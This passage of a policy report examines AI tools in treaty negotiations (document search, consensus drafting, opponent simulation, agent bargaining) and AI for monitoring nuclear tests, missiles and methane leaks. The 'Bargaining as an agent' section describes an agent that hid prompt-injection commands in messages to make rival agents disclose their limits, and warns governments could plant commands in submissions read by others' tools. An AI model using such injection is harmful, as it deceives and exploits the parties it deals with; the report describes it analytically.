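China may be more willing to exchange visits. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported in October that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories and that China had raised the idea. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reports, adds that the Americans were willing to include test sites, but that China still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal.

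## What AI tools do in negotiations and how well they have done

The newest decision aids are large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, draft documents and act as agents. A delegation can question one in private, and its opponents see neither the questions nor the answers. By contrast, the governments arguing over the 2020 tremor in China could examine the same recordings.

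Delegates already use these models to search documents and draft speeches. The best-known trials of AI mediation involved ordinary citizens and peace activists, not governments. Most of the evidence on simulating an opponent comes from laboratory tests. The agents known to bargain autonomously do so for companies.

### Searching and summarising

Attendance at the yearly UN climate summit rose from 30,372 delegates in 2015 to 54,148 in 2024, and the number of official documents grew by 27 per cent, according to UN Today. A large country can divide the reading among dozens of people. GIZ, the German government's development agency, points out in *Negotiate more effectively with AI* (2025) that countries from the Global South often sent very small delegations to the plastics treaty talks, sometimes just two people. It built a free, open-source application called NegotiateAI for those talks.

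GIZ and three German ministries, including the Foreign Office, then built a similar tool, NegotiateCOP, for the November 2025 climate summit in Brazil. According to *Small delegations, big impact*, from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), users can browse thousands of country submissions by topic, compare countries' positions, and ask questions in ordinary language. The tool also picks out "red lines", the points on which a government says it will not give way.

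Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that answers questions about the High Seas Treaty, which governments adopted in June 2023 to protect marine life outside national waters. They use it in *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* to explain how such tools usually work.

1. The user types a question.
2. A program searches a database of treaty documents for the most relevant passages.
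3. The program sends those passages to a language model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer, and the user can open the passages to check it.

The search is a weak point. If it misses a passage, the model can't use that passage, and the answer will read just as smoothly without it.

When Ziegler and colleagues asked the chatbot how the treaty shares the benefits of marine genetic resources, its answers consistently praised the treaty's fairness and largely left out the obstacles poorer countries would face in getting those benefits. The researchers suggest several causes. The model's training text may favour Western views, and rich countries' views take up a disproportionate share of the negotiating documents. Models can also misread polite diplomatic language, since a government that "would welcome further discussion" of a proposal may be trying to block it. Finally, the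 programmers' instructions to the model can introduce bias.

This was a close reading of individual answers, so it doesn't show how often the bias occurs. The chatbot also used 2023 technology, and models have improved a lot since. Ziegler and colleagues saw little reason to expect better models to remove the bias. They are probably right about bias that comes from the documents, because a better model would still draw on the same unbalanced set.

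Language models also sometimes guess when they lack the relevant information. A tool that supplies the model with the relevant passages should reduce guessing, but a delegate still can't tell from an answer's tone whether it is a guess.

The use of AI tools has spread well beyond the German ones. Some of Ziegler's co-authors had seen delegates at the UN using ChatGPT to draft statements, do background research and generate whole presentations. GainForest developed an assistant called Polly, and its *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs* describes teaching young negotiators from 14 countries to use it at the 2024 climate summit. Most were not native English speakers, and Polly could explain concepts, analyse texts and draft speeches. The organisers of Brazil's summit trained their own chatbot on UN climate documents and offered it in more than 50 languages (COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI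 chatbot specialising in global climate change*).

Small delegations are the fairest test of these tools because they have the most to gain. NegotiateCOP is free and requires no registration. Johannes Jacob, the German data scientist designing it, said it was "leveling the playing field" for countries such as El Salvador and Ivory Coast, according to PBS's *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks*.

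Whether he is right depends on what limits small delegations. Suppose 600 documents matter and one person can read 100 of them before the talks. A delegation of two can read 200, while a delegation of 40 can cover them all. A tool that triples reading speed would let the small delegation read all 600, and the large one would gain almost nothing. But if the small delegation's main problem is that it can't attend six meetings at once, faster reading won't help much. Neither BMZ nor GIZ offers evidence that small delegations using the tools got more of what they wanted.

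### Drafting compromise wording

In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, described how negotiators can use AI to draft agreements. According to the Russian news agency Prime's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам* (2026), he said a negotiator can load information into a model, ask what an agreement might look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully. He added that people must always check the results. The method may help one side prepare, but the draft it produces is that side's opening bid.

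A mediator needs wording that both sides can accept. The best-tested system for finding it is the Habermas Machine, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities introduced in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
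2. A language model writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best statements.
5. The members choose one and criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

The voting rule contains a value judgement. Suppose three delegates rank three drafts in the order A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. Draft A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so a majority rule selects it, although two delegates like it least. A rule that protects the least satisfied delegate would select B, which is nobody's last choice. Someone has to choose between these rules, much as someone had to decide which fish a critical load should protect. Tessler and colleagues point out that the choice of voting rule, at least, is explicit and easy to change.

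The 2024 experiments recruited 5,734 people in Britain to discuss topics such as immigration and climate change, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's just over 56 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before it.

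The human mediators were amateurs. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that the researchers randomly picked one member of each six-person group to mediate. The AI did somewhat better than these mediators, but an experienced chairman like Tommy Koh would be a much higher standard. The AI took seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

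After the members had written their criticisms, the machine tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. This could be useful in treaty talks that work by consensus, where a single government can block a text. But the participants in Britain were speaking only for themselves, while a diplomat who likes a statement still needs approval from ministers at home.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports two criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas had in mind. That conflict matters less in a treaty negotiation, where the purpose is to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández objects that a system's target, training data and voting method all reflect a particular idea of what deliberation is for. This objection applies fully to diplomacy.

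*Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate for people, so that they don't have to keep reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops. Governments that adopted this would still need people to approve the result, so it might only move the reading to the end of the process.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a trial of AI tools in diplomacy. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used them to produce joint statements. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. Software estimated how participants would have voted on statements they had not voted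 on, and identified those with support on every side. A language model condensed these into clear wording, which human experts reviewed before the participants took a final vote.

One method for finding common ground ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. If 80 people come from one side and 20 from the other, a statement that all 20 reject ranks low even if all 80 support it.

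| | Support on the larger side | Support on the smaller side | Overall support | Lowest support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 40% | 84% | 40% |
| Statement Y | 70% | 68% | 70% | 68% |

A simple vote would choose X, but this method chooses Y. The larger side therefore can't win by bringing more people.

The participants ended with ten statements, half of them addressed to world leaders. At least 84 per cent of every group supported each one, which is impressive for people whose communities were at war. But the participants had already chosen to work for peace, and there was no comparison group without AI, so the language model may have contributed little beyond tidy wording. Konya and colleagues call the work a case study, not research. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose software hosted the dialogues.

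The UN has run more than 60 dialogues on the same software since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. Stephanie Williams, a UN envoy, used the dialogues during the Libyan ceasefire negotiations. A mediator can learn from them which ideas have public support, but Konya and colleagues do not claim that the dialogues determined the terms of the ceasefire.

### Simulating the other side

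Negotiators often rehearse by having a colleague play the opponent. A language model can play that role at any hour and for any country, but the rehearsal is useful only if the model responds roughly as the real opponent would.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation by Payne in which language models led opposing states through a nuclear crisis. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never made a concession or withdrew. Governments do both. Khrushchev, for example, gave up on a full test ban and accepted a limited one. A delegate who practised against these models would get a misleading idea of how opponents respond to pressure.

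There is little public evidence that foreign ministries rehearse against simulated opponents. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a US State Department hub that encourages staff to experiment with AI in diplomatic work, but doesn't mention simulated opponents.

A model's advice can depend on which country it is advising. In a 2025 test, researchers from CSIS, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI gave seven models 400 scenarios and varied the countries involved. When the only options were to use force or not, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. All seven usually favoured cooperation, but somewhat less often when advising China, Russia or India than when advising the United States or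 Britain.

The 2026 test, by much of the same team, used eight newer models and 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 25 arms control scenarios, the choice was whether to cooperate with an agreement. The Chinese model GLM recommended against cooperating in 72 per cent of its responses and Google's Gemini in 69 per cent. Baidu's ERNIE, also Chinese, recommended cooperating in 59 per cent and OpenAI's GPT in 56 per cent. Chinese models were thus at both ends of the range. Given these differences, a ministry's choice of supplier could affect the advice its staff receive.

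The pattern by country also differed from the one in 2025. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest average for any country. The two tests used different models and different questions, so the difference isn't a reversal. But it suggests that a ministry can't assume a model's bias on one subject will be the same on another.

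Differences between countries in the models' answers may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good simulation should reflect them. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with the models', so they could measure differences but not accuracy.

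The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on 65 per cent of the arms control questions, ranging from 48 per cent for ERNIE to 86 per cent for Gemini. Agreement across five runs can be low even when a model usually gives the same answer. A model that gives its preferred answer nine times out of ten will give five identical answers only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But a delegate who asks once cannot tell whether the reply is the usual one.

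In a follow-up, the researchers let models reject all the listed options. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. This may be the most useful finding for diplomats, because negotiators spend most of their time on conditions. The main test may therefore have made the models look less flexible than they would be in a real conversation.

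### Bargaining as an agent

Companies already let software bargain for them. In 2022, Walmart began using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff had no time to handle individually. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case and describes a large competition, run from MIT, to find out which kinds of agent negotiate best.

Researchers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI agents, which all ran on the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini. In about 120,000 negotiations, the agents bargained with one another over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The researchers scored how much each agent won, how much the two sides gained in total, how the other side felt about the negotiation, and how quickly the agents finished.

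Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but won less for themselves in those deals, while dominant agents won more. Which approach is better depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. Suppose a warm agent closes 80 per cent of its negotiations and wins 60 points in each deal, while a dominant one closes 60 per cent and wins 70. If failure earns nothing, the warm agent averages 48 points and the dominant one 42. If each side could get 50 points elsewhere, the averages become 58 and 62. Governments content with the status quo, as many nuclear powers were during the test ban talks, are in the second position.

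The agent that won the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in ordinary messages so that the other side's model would follow them. It made opposing agents reveal the limits of what they would accept, then pressed them towards those limits. A seller who learns that the buyer would pay 100, for example, can hold out for 99 instead of splitting the difference. Nyhart and Samarasan had worried that people would lie to a bargaining program about their limits, whereas the risk with AI agents is that they will disclose them. Because of this tactic, the agent ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for how pleasant it was to negotiate with.

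The overall winner had its agent work thoroughly through both sides' priorities and limits before the talks, and kept the other side from extracting those notes. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the top 10 per cent for value claimed, total value created and the other side's satisfaction.

These results are weak evidence of how well an agent would negotiate a treaty, because the agents negotiated in pairs that met only once, ran on a model that is now far out of date, and had no legislature to satisfy. But the security problem also applies to tools that delegates use today. A government could in principle hide commands in an official submission, knowing that other delegations' search tools will read it.

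### How AI tools compare with earlier aids

Governments trusted RAINS partly because they had checked its inputs, no single country owned it, and every delegation worked from the same results. The American breakout calculation had none of these advantages. Some AI tools resemble RAINS in these respects, while others are closer to the American calculation.

| | RAINS | American breakout calculation | NegotiateCOP | General chatbot |
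|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IIASA, with funding from East and West | US government | German government bodies | Usually a technology company |
| Users | All delegations | One side | Anyone, free of charge | Each user in private |
| What opponents can check | The data and, in large part, the method | Part of the method | The submissions behind an answer | Very little |

NegotiateCOP is closer to RAINS, but Germany is itself a party to the climate talks. BMZ says that negotiators and experts from Germany and the Global South were equally involved in developing the tool, which should reassure writers who favor joint construction. It also says that the tool does not store users' questions. This matters because a delegation's questions would reveal what worries it, and users mostly have to trust Germany not to keep them.

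Ownership is a concern for large countries too. Dmitriev stressed that Russian models could help prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". The Agency of Political News (2026), a Russian outlet, said it was unclear whether he used a Russian model himself, because he had recently described his conversations with Grok, an American chatbot. A negotiator who enters confidential positions into a foreign company's model has to trust both the company and the government that regulates it.

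If most delegations use the same few models, they may share the same errors. RAINS had this weakness, but delegates knew they were all using it and could argue about its data. Two delegations that privately ask the same chatbot for a fair compromise might get similar drafts, and each might take the similarity as independent confirmation that its draft is fair. Using different models may not solve this. In the 2026 arms control test, only 10 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers, though 25 scenarios are too few to show that the other pairs give similar answers in general.

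Errors in language models are much harder to trace than errors in earlier models. Soviet scientists in 1959 could object to specific instruments and readings behind the American earthquake estimate, and officials who disliked a RAINS ceiling could look for the mistake in their fuel data or critical loads. Ziegler and colleagues note that most developers of popular language models keep the training data secret, and a model's answer comes from billions of numbers that have no such meaning individually. For the same reason, Jensen and colleagues could not explain why their models differed.

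Users can ask a tool to explain its answer, which works well for factual claims if the tool shows the passages it used, but less well for judgements. Jensen and colleagues asked for a short rationale with every answer, including answers that changed from one run to the next. A delegate could receive a sensible argument for cooperating and, on asking again, an equally sensible one for refusing.

The optimists make a stronger case that AI tools can help delegates understand technical material. Few delegates in the 1990s could have worked out alone that the percentile chosen for the critical loads determined which lakes the treaty would protect. A delegate today can ask a chatbot to explain a technical paper in Portuguese or Swahili, list its assumptions and say who gains from each. This could weaken the hidden influence that Patt described, at a price almost any delegation can afford, but researchers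 have not yet tested whether it does.

Supporters of these tools also argue that without them, a poor delegation often has no analysis at all. Pedro Ivo Ferraz da Silva, speaking for Brazil's summit presidency in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), said negotiators now face "information overload" as well as technical complexity. For a delegation of two, an imperfect summary that someone spot-checks is probably better than 500 unread documents, though delegations that short of time also have the least time to check summaries.

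### Effects on treaties so far

Nobody has yet traced a treaty outcome to any of these tools. Most of the evidence is about what delegates know and how fast they can work, which is the weakest way an aid can change a negotiation. Much of this evidence comes from the tools' developers.

The climate talks show no sign of a larger effect. NegotiateCOP had been available for a year when governments failed to agree on a pact at Antalya in November 2026, as Carbon Brief reported. The failure is weak evidence against the tool, because showing a delegate the EU's position on fossil fuels can't make the delegate's government accept it.

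AI tools may already have had effects that nobody can see. Unlike a RAINS scenario or a dated working paper, a chatbot's help leaves no public record, so a clause that a delegate worked out with one looks like any other. The AI Negotiation Forum plans to discuss its survey of negotiators and diplomats in January 2027, and the results may give a better idea of how many use AI. To find out whether AI changed a text, researchers would need delegations to record what they asked the tools and when, and eventually to release those records.

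## Does AI improve the monitoring of treaties?

AI has a clearer record as a measuring aid than as an adviser, because researchers can compare its output with what human analysts found in the same data. It already helps analysts search far more satellite images than they could alone, and it will probably help them search seismic recordings in a similar way. There is much less evidence that it makes governments more willing to accept the analysts' findings.

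### Finding events in seismic recordings

Software can help with three jobs in monitoring for nuclear tests.

1. Pick out the waves. A program marks the moments when a seismic wave seems to reach each station. Machine-learning programs learn this from recordings in which analysts have already marked the arrivals.
2. Group waves from different stations into events and locate each one.
3. Classify each event as an earthquake, an explosion or something else.

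Automatic programs often make mistakes when they combine detections from different stations into events. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts later rejected more than 58 per cent of the events in the automatic lists it examined from the test-ban treaty's data centre. The existing program considers only the stations that detected something, so it can combine unrelated waves from distant places into an event that never happened. Human analysts also consider which stations should have detected the event but didn't. If three stations each had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real event, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three would miss it is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Cohen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a few scores that a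 simple classifier can use and an analyst can inspect.

The CTBTO has developed its own program, NET-VISA, which uses a model of how waves travel to search for the most likely set of events behind all the detections (Shashkin 2025, *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*). An early version reportedly cut the number of missed events by 60 per cent (NDTV, *New Software Being Used to Detect Nuclear Tests*). According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a working group of member states has approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for analysts, who will still review the events.

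NET-VISA starts with estimates of where and how often events occur, then revises them using the data. If those estimates came only from past earthquakes, the program would need stronger evidence to report an event in a quiet region, where a government might prefer to hide a test. Member states should check built-in assumptions like this before they rely on the list of events.

### Too few nuclear tests to learn from

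Classifiers need many examples of each kind of event. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested a classifier on recordings from the Pacific Northwest, including 33,719 earthquakes and 3,490 explosions, none of them nuclear. The classifier correctly labelled 87 per cent of the earthquakes and 84 per cent of the explosions. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Six analysts reviewed 17 events that had been labelled as explosions but that the classifier had confidently identified as something else, and all six agreed that five were earthquakes. Several others resembled deep volcanic events, a category missing from the training data.

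*Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) included nuclear explosions among its seven categories and reported a best accuracy of 93.5 per cent. But overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance on rare events. In a year with 50,000 earthquakes and one nuclear test, a program that labelled every event an earthquake would be 99.998 per cent accurate and would miss the test.

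North Korea is the only country to have declared a nuclear test this century, and it carried out all six of its tests at one site. Older recordings from Nevada and Kazakhstan provide more examples, but the dispute over Soviet yields showed that a rule based on one site can fail badly at another. There are even fewer examples of small or muffled tests, which are now the main concern. Governments can partly make up for this shortage by setting off chemical explosives. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes one such explosion, the American tunnel explosion of September 2026, which imitated a muffled test.

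North Korea's tests have also made its test site harder to monitor. Phelan (2026) reports in *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* that scientists have recorded 1,399 earthquakes in the area since testing began. A classifier that learned to associate this location with nuclear tests could mistake many such earthquakes for tests.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

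Suppose a network records 50,000 earthquakes a year and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them as nuclear tests. It will raise 50 false alarms a year. If there is also one real test, which the classifier has a 90 per cent chance of detecting, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be real on average (0.9 ÷ 50.9). The error rate would have to fall to 0.002 per cent to reduce false alarms to one a year. The Pacific Northwest classifier mislabelled 13 per cent of earthquakes, which would mean 6,500 mistakes in 50,000, though not all of these earthquakes would be labelled as explosions.

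Analysts can easily check 50 alarms a year by estimating each event's depth, comparing its surface waves with its P-waves, and looking for radioactive gas. If a second check clears 98 per cent of the false alarms, only one is left. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and two programs trained on the same recordings may share their errors. A government looking for an excuse to accuse a rival would also have about one unchecked alarm a week to choose from.

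Better software would probably not have settled the dispute over the June 2020 tremor in China, because nobody has the recordings it would need to analyze.

### Counting missiles from space

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and inspectors chose a missile and counted its covered warheads. These inspections stopped years before the treaty expired, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired, the two governments were reportedly considering keeping to its limits informally, but it was unclear whether they would verify compliance (Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*).

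Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose using satellites instead of inspectors. Each government would help the other's satellites by opening silo doors at agreed times, painting codes on bombers and mobile launchers, and uncovering the front of a chosen missile. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would monitor air bases. An AI program would find, classify and count the bombers, then direct sharper cameras to read their codes. Similar programs would search for disturbed ground around weapons stores. Laying sand or metal chains across the access roads would make truck movements easier to detect.

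| Weapons | What satellites could show | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | New silos, and whether an open one seems loaded | Decoys or covers inside |
| Mobile launchers | The number on display at a base | Launchers on patrol |
| Submarines | The number in port, and open missile tubes | Whether a tube holds a missile, if the image isn't sharp enough |
| Bombers | Number, type and base | Small features that mark a nuclear version |
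| Warheads on a missile | An upper limit, if the owner uncovers them | Whether each one is real |
| Warheads in storage | New construction and heavy traffic | Transfers of a few weapons |

AI errors should do less harm in counting missile silos than in monitoring nuclear tests, because a silo stays in place for years while a test happens once. Analysts can look at the silos again and compare their count with the number the country declared.

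Warheads are the hardest part to monitor. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) predicted that, without inspections, each side would remain fairly confident about the other's missiles, launchers and bombers but become less sure about its warheads over time. Morić and Korda suggest that the parties could assume a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. This rule is easy to verify, but the resulting count can be badly wrong. If 400 missiles can each carry three warheads and the parties assume one per missile, the official total is 400 but the real total could be 1,200.

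Morić and Korda note that in January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the US government was still highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. They see this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations. This is encouraging, but Russia may not have attempted a large violation, in which case the monitoring's ability to detect one was not tested.

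The proposal therefore depends on cooperation almost as much as inspections did. The expiry of New START also ended the formal ban on interfering with the satellites that verify arms limits, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned. Satellites can't replace the regular contact between the two militaries that Inkstick's *Quit Playing Games with New START* lists as one of the benefits of inspections.

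### Finding methane leaks

UNEP already uses AI to monitor methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites. *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares each new satellite image with an earlier, cloud-free one of the same place and marks where a plume seems to be. Plumes are rare, so the team hand-labelled almost 88,000 images to get 5,534 with emissions, and added simulated plumes for training.

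The program was tested on 43,529 images from 2024, of which 1,813 showed plumes. At its standard setting it found 79 per cent of the plumes and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the other images. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 1 per cent but found only 58 per cent of the plumes. At those rates, the standard setting would correctly flag roughly 1,430 of the test images and wrongly flag 3,340, while the stricter setting would correctly flag about 1,050 and wrongly flag 420.

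| Setting | Plumes found | Plumes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,432 | 381 | 3,337 | 30% |
| Strict | 1,052 | 761 | 417 | 72% |

UNEP can accept many false alarms because its analysts check every detection before notifying anyone. Even with these false alarms, the analysts save work, because they would have to look through 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes by hand.

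A gas facility at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria had been leaking since at least 1999. UNEP began sending alerts based on the program's detections in June 2024, and the leak stopped that October. The operators confirmed that they acted because of the alerts, which is unusually good evidence that a monitoring aid changed what someone did. By July 2026 the alert system had contributed to more than 40 such fixes, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026).

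Most alerts have had no such result. UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* reported a 1 per cent response rate to about 1,200 notifications, counting any information about a plume as a response. UN News' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) reported that governments and companies were acting on about 12 per cent of alerts. The UN Secretary-General wants them to respond to 80 per cent.

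The system's documented successes are repaired methane leaks. In its July 2026 announcement, UNEP did not credit the system with changing any country's emissions report or climate pledge. One reason may be that these satellites reliably detect only large leaks. The program detected 5 of 13 controlled releases of 0.75 to 2 tonnes an hour. A national total also includes many smaller sources, so finding a few large leaks doesn't establish what the total should be. Carbon dioxide is even harder to trace to a single source because the air already contains so much of it.

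### Will the other side accept the result?

Supporters of open monitoring argue that governments no longer have to take a rival's word for what its spy satellites saw. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN at CTBTO Science and Technology Conference 2025* says commercial images provide "non-intrusive, shareable and actionable" evidence. Morić and Korda add that a government could publish such images to expose a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do. UNEP is releasing key data and code from its methane work, so a government that doubts an alert can examine the method as well as the image.

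The opposing worry is that an accused government can reject a finding if nobody can explain how the program reached it. Even a published neural network can be as hard to question as the secret American yield formula was. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that decisions about test-ban compliance must rest on physical reasoning that experts can follow. In their simulation, a method based on such reasoning could be more accurate than strong standard classifiers, especially when there were few training examples, as there are for nuclear tests.

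A government could also say that an image is fake. The best answer is a second image of the same place from a satellite owned by a different country or company. This works for a silo, which will still be there next week, but not for a truck that left an hour later. Publishing the original data and keeping a record of who handled it would help, though a government determined to deny a violation could still do so.

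Joint testing might make such denials less convincing. By July 2025, 25 national data centres had tested a new analysis interface that the United States supplied to the CTBTO, and their feedback went to the developers. The organisation planned another round of testing for 2026. Its 2025 science conference included a panel on machine learning with speakers from American, Russian, Dutch, German, Argentine and Egyptian institutions (CTBTO, *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing*, 2025). In *ML, DL and HPC*, Burnaev (2025) gave a Russian AI researcher's view of how these methods could change the CTBTO's work.

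This is a modest version of the joint seismic trials that preceded the test-ban treaty. A harder test would have rival governments run the same program on the same disputed events, without knowing the answers, and publish where their results differed. The CTBTO has the shared data and working relationships to attempt this, but the satellite proposal still lacks both, and Washington and Moscow have announced no joint trial of it.
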